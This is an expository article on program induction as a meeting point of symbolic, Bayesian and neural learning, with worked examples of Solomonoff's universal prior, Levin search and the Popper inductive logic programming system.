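# Program induction as a common framework for symbolic, neural and Bayesian learning

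## What it means to learn by finding a program

Program induction is the task of inferring a computer program from examples of its behaviour in order to run it on new cases. A learner that sees the input [1 2 3] produce the output [3 2 1] might guess that the hidden program reverses its input, and could then apply that guess to any other list. *Schema* (2026), a paper on software agents that explore unfamiliar environments, describes the task as a search for "executable explanations of examples".

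Ray Solomonoff first developed the idea between 1956 and 1964 as a theory of inductive inference. Later work led to FlashFill, a well-known feature of Microsoft Excel. The user types the desired result for a few cells, and the software infers a small text-editing program to fill in the rest of the column. Research on program induction draws on symbolic AI, Bayesian statistics and neural networks, and some researchers see it as a common framework for all three. Whether they are right depends partly on what the task consists of and what they mean by a common framework.

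### The five parts of a task

A program induction task has five parts: examples, a language, a prior, a likelihood and a search procedure.

The examples are the data. They are usually pairs of an input and its output, but in *DreamCoder*, Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020) also give their system a single image and have it look for a program that draws it. The language determines which programs the learner can consider. It may be a general-purpose language such as Python, or a domain-specific language (DSL), a small language whose built-in functions suit one kind of job, such as editing text. A language's built-in functions and constants are called its primitives.

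The prior gives each program a probability before the learner has seen any examples. Researchers often attach probabilities to the grammar of the language so that shorter expressions are more probable (Parab, 2026, *Towards a universal language of concepts*). One simple way to do this uses description length, the number of bits needed to write the program in a fixed code. A program of L bits gets the weight 2^−L, so each extra bit halves the weight.

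The likelihood is the probability that a given program assigns to the observed examples. For a deterministic program it is 1 if the program reproduces every output and 0 if it misses even one. For a program that makes random choices it can lie anywhere in between. Bayes' rule then combines prior and likelihood into the posterior, the probability of each program once the examples are in:

P(program | examples) = P(program) × P(examples | program) / Z

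Here Z is the sum of the numerator over all programs in the language, which makes the posterior add up to 1. When the likelihood is always 0 or 1, the formula gives zero probability to every program that doesn't fit the examples and rescales the rest. The examples don't change the ranking of the programs that fit, so any preference among them must come from the prior.

Computing the likelihood means running the program, but some programs never stop, and no general procedure can tell in advance which ones. Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, give every candidate a time limit and treat an overrun as an error output.

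The fifth part is the search procedure, which generates candidate programs for Bayes' rule to score. It might list programs from shortest to longest, sample them at random, or work backwards from the outputs. *Program Synthesis* (Gulwani, Polozov and Singh, 2017), a survey of the wider field, characterises a system by three features: how the user expresses what is wanted, which space of programs the system searches, and how it searches. Those correspond to the examples, the language and the search procedure. The Bayesian view adds the prior and the likelihood, though many systems that aren't intended to be Bayesian include a ranking function that plays much the same role as a prior.

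### Reverse or sort?

A very small language can illustrate all of this. It has eight symbols: the functions `reverse`, `sort` (into ascending order) and `cons` (which puts an item at the front of a list), the empty list `nil`, the input `x`, and the numbers `1`, `2` and `3`. Each symbol therefore takes 3 bits. Brackets need no bits, because every function takes a fixed number of arguments, so the symbols alone determine where an expression ends.

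The learner gets one example, [1 2 3] → [3 2 1]. The table compares three programs that fit it.

| Program | Length | Prior weight | Posterior among the three | Output for [5 2 9] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(reverse x)` | 6 bits | 1/64 | 0.89 | [9 2 5] |
| `(reverse (sort x))` | 9 bits | 1/512 | 0.11 | [9 5 2] |
| `(cons 3 (cons 2 (cons 1 nil)))` | 21 bits | 1/2,097,152 | 0.00003 | [3 2 1] |

All three programs have a likelihood of 1, so the posterior is each prior weight divided by the sum of the three. `(reverse x)` is 3 bits shorter than `(reverse (sort x))`, so it is eight times as probable. The constant list in the bottom row ignores its input and stores the answer, so it fits the example but would be useless on anything else. It is 15 bits longer than `(reverse x)`, which makes it 32,768 times less probable.

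Now the learner gets a second example, [5 2 9] → [9 2 5]. Only `(reverse x)` produces that output, so its posterior rises to 1. The first example was a poor choice by the teacher because its input was already in ascending order, so reversing the list and sorting it in descending order gave the same result.

These three are not the only programs that fit, however. `(reverse (reverse (reverse x)))` takes 12 bits, passes both tests, and does exactly what `(reverse x)` does on every list there is. Differently written programs can behave identically, and a learner that cares about predictions ought to pool their probabilities. In the toy language one can do this by hand. After the first example, counting every chain of `reverse` and `sort` that fits, the odds for reversing over sorting downwards drop from 8 to 1 to exactly 6 to 1, since there are more roundabout ways to write the downward sort.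 (Sorting twice changes nothing, and neither does reversing before sorting.)

In a realistic language, no algorithm can take any two pieces of code and decide whether they agree on all inputs, a result that Chan and Cotterell trace to Rice (1953). They therefore use "program" for the input–output behaviour and "implementation" for a particular piece of code, and group together implementations that agree on a finite random sample of N inputs. Implementations in the same group may still differ on other inputs, but the error can be bounded. With probability at least 1 − δ, any program with prior probability p that matches the target on the whole sample will be wrong on at most a fraction (ln(1/p) + ln(1/δ))/N of inputs drawn from the same source. For a program with a prior of 1/64, a sample of 100 inputs and 95% confidence, the bound is about 7%. A less probable program needs a larger sample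 for the same guarantee.

The toy example also depends on the language's primitives. If a primitive that sorts downwards replaced `sort`, the downward sort would be a 6-bit program. After the first example, it would then be as probable as `(reverse x)`, even though the data and Bayes' rule had not changed. The language is therefore part of the learner's inductive bias, meaning whatever makes it prefer one hypothesis over others that fit the data equally well.

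### Neighbouring tasks

Program induction is a kind of program synthesis, the task of producing a program from any statement of what it should do. Such a statement can be complete. For example, *A Deductive Approach to Program Synthesis* (Manna and Waldinger, 1978) specifies sorting for every list by requiring that the output be in nondecreasing order and be a permutation of the input. The method is to prove that a suitable output exists for each legal input, using rules that ensure the proof shows how to find it, and then to extract the program from the proof. A program derived this way is correct, and if several programs satisfy the specification, any of them will do.

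Examples do not guarantee that the program found is the right one. According to Gulwani and colleagues, millions of FlashFill programs may fit a single pair such as "John Smith" → "Smith, J.", and most of them do not do what the user intended. Devlin, Uesato and colleagues (2017) note more generally in *RobustFill* that agreement with the examples is necessary but not sufficient for a program to be right. People accept this ambiguity because examples are easy to give, whereas a full logical specification is often as hard to write as the program.

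Program induction differs from fitting the parameters of a formula. Someone who fits the line y = ax + b to a set of points also learns from examples, but the form of the answer is fixed beforehand and they only have to find two numbers. In program induction the form is unknown too, including whether the program has a loop, which functions it calls, and in what order. One can change the number a slightly and see whether the fit improves, but one can't move `sort` slightly towards `reverse`, so finding a program's structure requires a different method. *Neurosymbolic Programming* (Chaudhuri, Ellis and colleagues, 2021) separates this discrete structure from a program's real-valued parameters and surveys methods that look for both at once. Learning a single program can therefore involve both program induction and parameter fitting. In an example from Chaudhuri's *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis*,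 a learned rule for whether two laboratory mice are sniffing each other has an if-then-else structure, found by program induction, and its tests on distance and acceleration contain fitted numbers.

The last related idea is transduction, which means predicting the output for a new input directly from the examples, without writing down a program. A neural network might take in [1 2 3] → [3 2 1] together with the new input [5 2 9] and return [9 2 5], without producing a function that anyone could inspect or run again. *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* (Li, Hu et al., 2024) contrasts this with induction, in which the learner first finds a function f that reproduces the training outputs and then applies f to the test input. An inductive learner can run a candidate function on the training examples and discard it if it fails, but it may find no function that works.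 A transductive learner always gives an answer but has no comparable way to check it.

The meaning of "induction" varies between papers. Devlin and colleagues use "neural program induction" for networks that generate the output directly and keep any program latent in their internal state, and "neural program synthesis" for networks that write code. Gulwani and colleagues make a similar distinction in their survey from the same year. What these works call neural program induction is closer to what Li and colleagues call transduction, so readers can mistake results from that period for results about the opposite method.

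### Two obstacles

Learning by finding a program takes more than applying Bayes' rule to programs. In the doctoral thesis *Algorithms for learning to induce programs*, Ellis (2020) defends programs as an expressive, interpretable and reusable form of knowledge that generalises from few examples, and names two primary obstacles to learning them. The space of all programs is infinite, so the learner needs a strong prior to steer it towards the right ones. Even with a good prior, searching that space effectively is generally intractable.

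The second problem is the number of candidates to search, which is large even in the toy language. There are about two million strings of seven symbols, the length of the constant list, and each further symbol multiplies the number by eight. The search spaces for realistic programs are far larger. Gulwani and colleagues report that the best superoptimiser of 2017, a tool that looks for shorter versions of a given function, could explore a space of 10^79 programs. To discover an expert's implementation of MD5, a standard function for computing checksums, it would have needed to explore a space of 10^5943 programs, which faster hardware would not make feasible.

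For a long time researchers got around both obstacles by hand-designing a DSL in which the programs they hoped to find were short, and then a search algorithm that exploited the peculiarities of that DSL. Ellis and colleagues argue that this reliance on hand design is why program induction had made relatively little impact on AI despite its successes in particular domains. *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) adds that people also have to define the prior and the likelihood, which is not always straightforward. A narrow language makes the search feasible but may not contain the program that the user wants, and broadening the language to include it also adds vastly more competing programs.

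### Three traditions and three kinds of unity

The symbolic tradition represents knowledge as explicit expressions in a formal language and manipulates them by rule. It supplies program induction with programming languages, exact ways to run and check candidate programs, and most of the classical search methods, such as enumeration and logical deduction. Chaudhuri and colleagues recount that it has long had trouble with uncertain knowledge and raw sensory input.

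The Bayesian tradition treats learning as revising degrees of belief, and it has strongly influenced psychology. In *Learning as Program Induction*, Bramley, Schulz and colleagues (2018) point out that in open-ended situations, thinking of the right hypothesis is often much harder than choosing among hypotheses one already has. Bayesian models built on symbolic programs have matched human behaviour well, but *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026) observes that they did so within narrow domains, using a representation tailored to each.

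Neural methods learn by adjusting a network's numerical weights to fit data. Some don't use explicit programs, but *DeepCoder* (2016) proposed combining networks with existing search techniques rather than replacing those techniques. The network predicts properties of the program from the examples, and a conventional search uses these predictions to find the program. Language models are now another source of candidate programs.

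The claim that program induction "unifies" these traditions could mean that one mathematical framework covers them all. In this framework, a symbolic search looks for programs with nonzero likelihood, a preference for short programs is a prior, and a network that proposes programs approximates a posterior. The purest version is Solomonoff's universal prior, which weights all programs for a universal computer by their length and which no computer can calculate. A framework of this kind can therefore be correct without showing how to build a learner. Fitting a method into it can also reveal little, because with some ingenuity one can redescribe a great many learning methods in Bayesian terms. The redescription is useful if it leads to a method or a prediction that the separate traditions would have missed.

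More modestly, program induction can be read as a division of labour in which symbolic methods define and check programs, probability theory weighs them, and neural networks propose them. According to Chaudhuri and colleagues, a neural network can help symbolic methods by guiding discrete choices and handling perception, while symbolic structure helps the network by constraining what it learns. The methods can be combined this way without sharing a theory. *DeepCoder*, for example, divides the work between a network and a search procedure without computing a posterior over programs.

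The claim could instead be about engineering, that someone has built one working system out of all three. *Library Learning for Neurally-Guided Bayesian Program Induction*, by Ellis, Morales and colleagues, names the combination in its title. Its successor, DreamCoder, learns a symbolic language that serves as its prior and a neural network that approximates the posterior. A working system is better evidence than a redescription because it can fail. But DreamCoder's tasks come from only eight domains, including list processing, drawing and physics formulas, and success on them doesn't show how much of learning in general has the same form.

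## Solomonoff's prior over all programs

Solomonoff's prior covers every program that a computer can run, so his theory has no separate domains, whereas a system such as DreamCoder needs a starting language for each one. In *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, Solomonoff (1964) considered how to extrapolate a very long sequence of symbols that presumably contains everything relevant to the prediction. The paper offered four models but few rigorous results about them. In one model, the prior probability of a sequence depends on the lengths of the inputs that make a universal computer print it. Leonid Levin, a student of Andrey Kolmogorov, made the mathematics precise around 1970, as Sterkenburg (2026) recounts in the critical introduction *Solomonoff Induction*.

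Learning a program from examples can be treated as sequence prediction, because a list of input–output pairs is also a sequence. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, write such problems as x₁, f(x₁), x₂, f(x₂) and so on, followed by a new input, so that the next symbol is the answer. The learner does not need to name the function f. It adds up the predictions of all the programs that fit, whereas most program induction systems return a single program. Solomonoff (2009), in *Algorithmic Probability*, reports that the two approaches give about the same results when one model is far better than the rest. Keeping many models helps a learner that has further problems to solve, since it can reuse parts of models that were not the best for earlier problems.

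### Random bits into a universal machine

A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer. It has a head that moves along an endless tape, reading and writing symbols according to a fixed table of rules. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine if its input begins with a description of that machine. Ordinary programming languages are also universal, apart from memory limits.

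The version in Solomonoff (2013), *The Application of Algorithmic Probability to Problems in Artificial Intelligence*, a paper that first appeared in 1986, has three tapes. The machine reads its input from left to right, writes its output from left to right, and does its working on a third tape. It can't go back and change its output, so further input can only extend what is already there. Now let a coin flip decide each input bit. The algorithmic probability of a string x is the probability that the output begins with x:

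M(x) = Σ 2^−length(p)

The sum runs over the minimal inputs p, which are those that make the machine print x (and perhaps more after it) but no longer do so if any bits are cut off the end. No minimal input is the beginning of another, so a sequence of coin flips can begin with at most one of them, and their probabilities add. The predicted probability that the next bit after x is a 1 is M(x1) / (M(x0) + M(x1)).

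A machine with three instructions is much too simple to be universal, but it is enough to show the calculation.

| Start of the input | What the machine prints |
|---|---|
| `0` | a copy of the rest of the input |
| `10` | 0s forever |
| `11` | four 0s, then nothing more, although it keeps running |

Suppose the output so far is 0000. The minimal inputs for it are `00000`, `10` and `11`, so M(0000) = 1/32 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 17/32. If the next bit is 0, the possible inputs are `000000` and `10`, so M(00000) = 1/64 + 1/4 = 17/64. If the next bit is 1, the only possible input is `000001`, so M(00001) = 1/64. The predicted probability of another 0 is therefore 17/18. After ten 0s, this probability would be 1,025/1,026.

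In an ordinary probability distribution, M(00000) and M(00001) would add up to M(0000). Here they add up to only 9/32, and the missing 1/4 is the probability of the instruction that outputs nothing more after four 0s. A function that can lose probability in this way is called a semi-measure. A universal machine also has such programs. Solomonoff's prediction formula corrects for the loss by dividing by the sum of M for the two continuations. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, mentions the alternative of treating the missing part as the probability that the sequence has ended.

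Rathmanner and Hutter derive the preference for short programs by giving equal weight to every input of some large length, say 20 bits. A 6-bit program forms the start of 2^14 = 16,384 of those inputs, which all give the same output if the program ignores whatever follows it. A 9-bit program forms the start of only 2^11 = 2,048, so the shorter program has eight times the weight, as in the toy language.

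### Kolmogorov complexity

The shortest program that prints x contributes most to the sum, and its length is the Kolmogorov complexity of x, written K(x). A string of one thousand 9s has low complexity because a short loop prints it. A typical random thousand-digit number has no description much shorter than the number itself. According to Rathmanner and Hutter, M(x) is approximately 2^−K(x), although Sterkenburg notes that the match isn't exact, even up to a constant factor.

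No algorithm can compute K(x) for every x. The length of any program that prints x is an upper bound on K(x), but a shorter program might still be running without having printed anything, and there is no general way to tell whether it ever will. Solomonoff points out that we can never know that a sequence is random, only that we have looked for regularities for a long time and found none.

After n 1s in a row, M gives a 0 a probability of roughly 2^−K(n), because a program that prints n 1s and then a 0 has to specify n. One million is easier to specify than 982,093, so M, oddly, gives a higher probability to a 0 after one million 1s than after 982,093. Rathmanner and Hutter defend this as reasonable caution about simple numbers and point out that both probabilities are tiny.

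### Why the mixture makes few mistakes

The main guarantee applies to any weighted mixture of predictors. Let μᵢ(x) be the probability that predictor i gives to the sequence x, and let w(i) be its weight. All the weights are positive and they add up to at most 1. The mixture is then

ξ(x) = Σ w(i) μᵢ(x)

An input to a universal machine can begin with the code for any other machine, so Solomonoff's prior M is a weighted sum of the output probabilities of all those machines. Machines with shorter codes get larger weights.

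To score a predictor, take the probability q that it gave to the bit that actually came next and charge it −log₂ q bits. A predictor that was certain and right loses nothing. One that gave the actual bit a probability of 1/2 loses 1 bit, and one that gave it 1/1,024 loses 10. Sterkenburg gives a short proof that the mixture can't lose much more than any of its members:

1. Multiplying a predictor's successive next-bit probabilities gives its probability for the whole sequence. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, so predictor i's total loss on x is −log₂ μᵢ(x), and the mixture's is −log₂ ξ(x).
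2. ξ(x) is a sum of terms that are never negative, and one of them is w(i) μᵢ(x). Hence ξ(x) ≥ w(i) μᵢ(x). This property is called dominance.
3. Taking −log₂ of both sides reverses the inequality: −log₂ ξ(x) ≤ −log₂ μᵢ(x) − log₂ w(i).

The mixture's total loss therefore exceeds predictor i's by at most −log₂ w(i) bits. This bound holds for every sequence, regardless of its length or source. The probability lost by a semi-measure does not weaken the bound, because dividing by the sum of the two continuations' probabilities can only raise the probability of the observed bit.

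Suppose a deterministic rule generates the sequence and has weight 2^−20 in the mixture. The rule loses nothing, so the mixture loses at most 20 bits in total. Each time the mixture gives the actual next bit a probability of one half or less, it loses at least 1 bit, so this can happen at most 20 times, even if the sequence runs forever. A probability of 1/1,024 or less loses at least 10 bits, so the mixture can give the actual bit a probability that low at most twice.

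The bound doesn't restrict when these mistakes happen. If the rule is to print 0s for a million steps and then 1s, the mixture will probably predict very well until the switch and then be badly wrong.

A similar bound holds for random sources. If a b-bit program describes the true probabilities, the squared differences between them and M's predictions have an expected sum over the whole sequence below b ln √2, or about 0.35b. For a 20-bit program, that is less than 7. Solomonoff compares this with conventional statistics, where the total error grows with the logarithm of the number of observations. The difference arises because statistical models usually have parameters with infinitely many digits, while the source here has a finite description.

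### The argument that induction is solved

Rathmanner and Hutter believe that these results go a long way towards solving the philosophical problem of induction, which is how past observations can justify predictions. Their case depends on five premises:

1. Any inductive problem can take the form of predicting a sequence.
2. Computable processes generate the sequences that people encounter.
3. The universal mixture learns to predict every such sequence.
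4. The choice of universal machine makes little difference.
5. Computable approximations can put the theory into practice.

One advantage of Solomonoff's prior is that it lets a learner become confident in universal generalisations. Suppose there are a million ravens, and a learner starts with a uniform prior over the proportion that are black. After seeing 1,000 ravens, all black, this learner assigns a probability of only 1,001/1,000,001, or about 0.1%, to all ravens being black. Rathmanner and Hutter regard that as absurd. A prior over programs gives some weight to the exact rule "always black" from the start, and they show that the probability of the generalisation tends to 1 if the process producing the observations is computable and never yields a non-black raven.

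One objection to the premise about sequences is that a problem can be encoded as bits in many ways, and what looks simple in one encoding may look complicated in another. Neth gives the example of the state of the stock market. But if a program can translate between two encodings, switching adds only the length of that program to the descriptions. The objection then becomes part of the larger dispute about the choice of machine.

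Rathmanner and Hutter support the premise that the world is computable by arguing that scientific models consist of precise rules, which a Turing machine can follow if it also has a source of random bits for quantum events. Sterkenburg finds the claim hard to evaluate and quotes the statistician Mark Schervish's remark that nature may not share statisticians' computational limits.

A defender doesn't need this premise, however, because the proof about total loss doesn't depend on any assumption about the source. On any sequence, the mixture does nearly as well as every computable predictor it contains. Sterkenburg compares this with the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's attempt to vindicate induction by showing that it succeeds whenever any method would. If people can only use computable predictors, a method that nearly matches all of them seems as good as anyone could want.

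### Putnam's diagonal argument

In 1963, the philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument that bears on whether people could use the mixture itself as a method. He was criticizing Rudolf Carnap's attempt to construct a formal logic of induction. Putnam held that a universal method should be able to learn every computable pattern and should itself be computable, and he proved that no method can meet both requirements.

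For any computable predictor, there is a computable sequence that it predicts badly. At each step, the next bit of the sequence is 0 if the predictor assigns 1 a probability of at least one half, and 1 otherwise. A program can generate this sequence because the predictor is computable. The predictor never gives the actual next bit a probability above one half, so it loses at least 1 bit at every step, while the program that generates the sequence would predict it perfectly.

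For example, if a predictor always gives each bit a probability of one half, the construction produces 0000…, which the predictor never learns. A better predictor would learn that sequence but fail on a more complicated one.

The universal mixture escapes only because it isn't computable. Computing a mixture of all computable probability distributions would require a list of them, and any program that lists them all must also include programs that never finish their calculations. Solomonoff and Levin's approach admits those programs too, so it needs semi-measures. A program can list this wider class, which includes M. A program can also approximate M(x) from below by running more and more inputs for longer and longer and adding up the weights of those that have printed x.

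But a prediction is a ratio of two such quantities, and the ratio can move up or down as the approximations improve. It eventually settles on the right value, but a forecaster has to stop at some point and cannot tell when the ratio is close. Sterkenburg points out that if the forecaster uses a computable rule to decide when to stop, the predictor is computable and Putnam's argument applies to it. Without such a rule, nobody could carry out the method.

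Solomonoff gave a version of the same construction in 2009 but drew a different conclusion. No computable method can find every regularity, so he considered incomputability a desirable feature of a method that can. He argued that, in practice, a forecaster can use an approximation without knowing how far it is from the ideal. It is enough to have an estimate of future errors, a good way to search for models, and a quick way to compare them. Testing on held-out data can provide the error estimate. Solomonoff searched with a variant of Levin search and compared models by their length in bits plus their total loss on the data.

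Solomonoff also described algorithmic probability as a "gold standard" for induction. Rathmanner and Hutter support this with an analogy to chess, where searching every line to the end of the game would give perfect play. No computer will ever complete that search, but programs that approximate it beat world champions. Rathmanner and Hutter see little practical difference between an impossible calculation and one that would take far too long, although they acknowledge that useful approximations may be easier to find for the second.

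Sterkenburg doubts that the standard gives much guidance. For any computable predictor, one can design a universal machine and time limits that make the predictor count as an approximation to Solomonoff's ideal. The approximation also loses the property that made the ideal attractive, its reliability on all computable sequences. Solomonoff's practical advice still holds despite this criticism, but mostly because tests on held-out data work for any predictor, whether or not it uses a universal prior.

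### The choice of machine

M depends on which universal machine reads the random bits. The standard reply is the invariance theorem. Let U and V be two universal machines, and let c be the length of a program that allows U to run anything written for V. Then for every string x,

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c

Putting the translation program in front of a program for V lets it run on U. The translation program's length, c bits, doesn't depend on x. M_U(x) is therefore at least 2^−c times M_V(x), so changing machines adds at most c bits to the bound on total loss.

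Whether c is small depends on how much data there is. Suppose the translation takes 1,000 bits. A rule with weight 2^−20 on V may then have a weight as low as 2^−1,020 on U, which raises the limit on mistakes from 20 to 1,020. The difference hardly matters if the data is a billion bits long. But a FlashFill user types a few short examples, and with so little data the guarantee may not rule out a predictor that is wrong every time.

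Neth illustrates the problem with Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction". An emerald is grue if it is green and someone has already observed it, or blue and nobody has. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue, but the two descriptions predict different colours for the next one. In Python, a program that prints 0s forever is shorter than one that prints ten 0s and then 1s. In a language with suitable primitives, the second program would be shorter, and a learner using such a "gruesome" machine could see ten 0s and expect a 1. Replacing `sort` in the toy language had a similar effect.

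Rathmanner and Hutter acknowledge that any string, however complicated, has complexity 1 on some universal machine. They call this a philosophical nuisance that arises only with contrived machines. They propose that a machine is natural if a short interpreter for it exists on an agreed reference machine. They admit that there is no agreed reference machine, and that choosing the most natural one would be circular.

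More data, including data from outside the task, can compensate for a poor choice of machine. Solomonoff argued in 1986 that with enough data, the predictions become relatively insensitive to that choice. Rathmanner and Hutter's bound on future errors shows how earlier data can reduce later errors. If a sequence repeats an image whose complexity is a million bits, the bound on total errors is around a million. Once the learner has seen the image, however, a short program can copy it, and the bound on the remaining errors is very small. Long experience could similarly supply much of what an unsuitable machine lacks. Solomonoff hoped to provide that experience through training sequences of increasingly difficult problems.

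In 2009 Solomonoff also gave a quite different reply, that the choice of machine is a way to include what one knows before seeing the data. He had long considered the dependence on a machine a serious flaw and had looked for an objective choice, but when he thought he had found one, he realised that he had no use for it. He compared a physician who goes strictly by the book with one who also draws on experience with patients, and said that a lawyer might prefer to defend the first in court but a patient would do better with the second. According to the summary of a 2003 report in his *Abstracts of Selected Publications*, good predictions usually require a different universal distribution for each problem domain.

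This advice is sensible, but following it means giving up the premise that the choice of machine matters little. It also brings the theory much closer to the hand-designed DSLs used in practical program induction.

### Neth's dilemma

Those who want the prior to be objective have another answer to the problem of gruesome machines, which is that the choice of machine affects only the early predictions. Any two Solomonoff priors dominate each other, so they agree about which events have probability zero. A theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins then implies that their predictions almost surely converge as the data accumulate.

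Neth argues that this answer conflicts with the usual answer to incomputability, which is to use a computable approximation. For every computable prior, Putnam's construction produces a computable sequence on which the prior gives each actual bit a probability of at most one half. The prior therefore gives the first n bits a probability of at most 2^−n, and the whole infinite sequence a probability of zero. Two approximations may have different sequences of this kind, so one may give zero probability to a sequence that has positive probability under the other. The theorem's condition then fails, and the two are no longer certain to converge. Neth cites a result by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that at least one of them must then give positive probability to the two moving towards maximal disagreement as they are updated on the same evidence.

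For example, one computable prior is certain that the sequence is 0000…, and another gives 0 and 1 equal probability at every bit. If the data are all 0s, the first always predicts 0 with certainty, while the second still gives the next 0 a probability of one half, however long the sequence gets.

One could require all acceptable approximations to rule out the same sequences. They would then converge, but only because everyone had agreed in advance to ignore certain computable patterns, and the universal prior was supposed to make that unnecessary. One could also treat the approximations only as tools for calculating the predictions of one's real prior, which remains Solomonoff's. But Neth doubts that a person or a machine can have an incomputable prior, since any physical agent can probably represent and act on only a computable one.

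The dilemma removes the guarantee of convergence, but two sensible approximations might still agree on everything anyone ever observes. Relying on that agreement, however, means relying on a sensible choice of machine and approximation, and convergence was supposed to make that choice unimportant.

### What work does simplicity do?

Occam's razor is the principle of preferring simpler hypotheses. Rathmanner and Hutter see Solomonoff's theory as a fundamental justification for it, because a predictor that starts by treating all inputs alike ends up favouring short descriptions and performs very well.

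Sterkenburg replies that the guarantee others credit to simplicity comes from dominance. The proof needs every predictor to have a positive weight, but simpler predictors don't need larger weights. Suppose a mixture gives a rule with a 1,000-bit program the weight 2^−20, and a rule with a 20-bit program the weight 2^−1,000. The mixture's extra loss relative to either rule is still bounded. It will learn the complicated rule quickly but may make up to 1,000 mistakes on the simple one.

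Sterkenburg also cites a representation theorem that weakens the link between Solomonoff's prior and description length. One can define the same class of Solomonoff priors with many other random sources in place of fair coin flips, and the weight of an input then no longer depends simply on its length. Every predictor also corresponds to some way of measuring description length, and so favours what is simple by some measure.

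Rathmanner and Hutter have a reasonable answer to part of this. They show that no computable mixture ξ can beat M by more than about K(ξ) bits, the length of the shortest description of ξ. For the mixture with the swapped weights, however, K(ξ) could be about 1,000 bits, because its description must specify the complicated rule. With little data, that bound is too loose to show that the simplicity weighting is better.

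Any mixture that gives positive weight to infinitely many rules must favour some over others, because the weights can add up to at most 1 only if nearly all of them are tiny. Favouring short programs helps a learner if short programs generate most of the data it sees. Rathmanner and Hutter think they do, citing the success of fractal compression on images of natural scenery and the high frequency of simple numbers on the internet. This evidence about the world supports Occam's razor in a way that the theorem cannot. Sterkenburg advises working out which assumptions a particular learner makes and what kinds of data they suit.

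## Symbolic methods and the search for a program

Solomonoff's prior gives every program a weight but doesn't provide a practical way to find a good one. In 1973 Leonid Levin published a general search method for problems whose solutions are quick to check. Program induction often fits that description, since checking a candidate means running it on the examples.

### Levin search

Levin search works in phases. In phase i, it runs every program p for at most 2^i × P(p) steps, where P(p) is the prior weight 2^−length(p). The search stops as soon as a program solves the problem. Each phase runs a finite number of programs, because those with a limit below one step are left for a later phase. The step limit also prevents a program that never halts from blocking the search.

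In the toy language from earlier, `(reverse x)` is 6 bits long. Suppose running it on the example and checking the result takes 4 steps. The program gets one step in phase 6, two in phase 7 and four in phase 8, when it succeeds. Phases 1 to 8 take at most 2 + 4 + … + 256 = 510 steps.

The general argument, which Chedid (2017), in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*, credits to Solomonoff, is short:

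1. Phase i takes at most 2^i steps, because the weights of all the programs add up to at most 1.
2. Phases 1 to k together therefore take fewer than 2^(k+1) steps.
3. A solution of l bits that needs t steps succeeds in the first phase k for which 2^k × 2^−l is at least t. If t is a power of two, then 2^k = 2^l × t, and the whole search takes fewer than 2^(l+1) × t steps. For other values of t, rounding up to the next phase at most doubles this.

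The search thus takes about 2^l times as long as running the solution. This factor depends on the length of the program but not on the size of the problem, which is why theorists call the method asymptotically optimal. But the factor doubles with every added bit, so hardly anyone uses the method in its pure form. Schaul and Schmidhuber point out in *Towards Practical Universal Search* that for some problems the fastest solution is unlikely to fit into 50 bits of a general-purpose language, and at 50 bits the factor is already 2^50, or about 10^15. If such a program ran for one microsecond, finding it could take 36 years or more.

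Marcus Hutter's 2002 algorithm reduces the factor to 5 by searching for proofs that a program is correct and fast. But it also adds a fixed amount of running time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof, so in practice the large overhead only moves from the factor to the added time.

Schaul and Schmidhuber's remedy is to give short codes to a few powerful instructions that suit the problem. They consider the trade-off between a general language and a fast search unavoidable. In the extreme case, the language contains only one program, which needs no bits. They tested a language fairly close to that extreme, whose programs were calls to two existing solvers for logic problems, one of them with various random seeds. The search was never more than three times slower than the better solver. Schmidhuber's Optimal Ordered Problem Solver instead makes solutions shorter by reusing programs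 that solved earlier problems.

None of these versions of Levin search uses one program's failure to rule out others. If `(sort x)` gives the wrong answer, the search moves on to the next program, even when the failure implies that thousands of others must fail too. Other symbolic methods save most of their effort by inferring which programs must fail and skipping them.

### One failure, many exclusions

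Inductive logic programming (ILP), which Stephen Muggleton founded as a field in 1991, learns programs that consist of logical rules. The learner receives positive examples, usually some negative ones, and background knowledge, meaning facts and relations that its rules can mention. Cropper and Dumančić (2020), in *Inductive Logic Programming At 30*, contrast these inputs with the tables of data used in many kinds of machine learning. Background knowledge can include relations that no finite table could hold, such as addition over the natural numbers.

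*Learning programs by learning from failures* (Cropper and Morel, 2020) introduced Popper, an ILP system named after the philosopher Karl Popper for his idea that hypotheses can be refuted. The system repeatedly generates a program that satisfies its current constraints, tests it on the examples, and turns any failure into new constraints.

Their example task is to learn what it means for B to be the last item of a list A. The positive examples are that "a" is the last letter of "laura" and "e" is the last letter of "penelope". The negative examples are "m" for "emma" and "e" for "james". For simplicity, they consider only eight candidate programs.

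| B is the last item of A if B is… | Result |
|---|---|
| the first item of A | Fails: too specific |
| the first item of A, and A is empty | Excluded without a test |
| the first item of both A and A reversed | Excluded without a test |
| the second item of A | Fails: too general |
| the second item of A, or the first item of A reversed | Excluded without a test |
| the second item of A, or the third | Excluded without a test |
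| the first item of A reversed | Fits all four examples |
| (a longer program using `tail` and `reverse`) | Never needed |

Popper begins with the rule "the first item", which fails on "laura" because its first letter is "l". Adding a condition to a rule can't make it cover more cases, so no stricter version of this rule can cover "laura" either. Popper therefore removes the two stricter candidates without running them.

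Popper next tests the rule "the second item". It happens to fit both positive examples, since the second letter is "a" in "laura" and "e" in "penelope". But it also gives "m" for "emma", which is a negative example. In the kind of logic program that Popper learns, adding a rule never withdraws a conclusion, so every program that includes this rule makes the same mistake. Popper therefore removes all of these programs, including one that contains the correct rule alongside the faulty one. It finds the answer on its third test.

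Skipping a few tests saves little with eight candidates, but one of Cropper and Morel's experiments involved about 10^16 possible rules. Popper avoids listing them by describing the permitted programs in a logical language and having a constraint solver find one that satisfies every constraint learned so far. Because it tries smaller programs first and its constraints never exclude a correct one, it returns the smallest program in its language that fits the examples. Many older ILP systems built their programs one rule at a time, which was often efficient but tended to produce overly specific programs and made recursion hard to learn.

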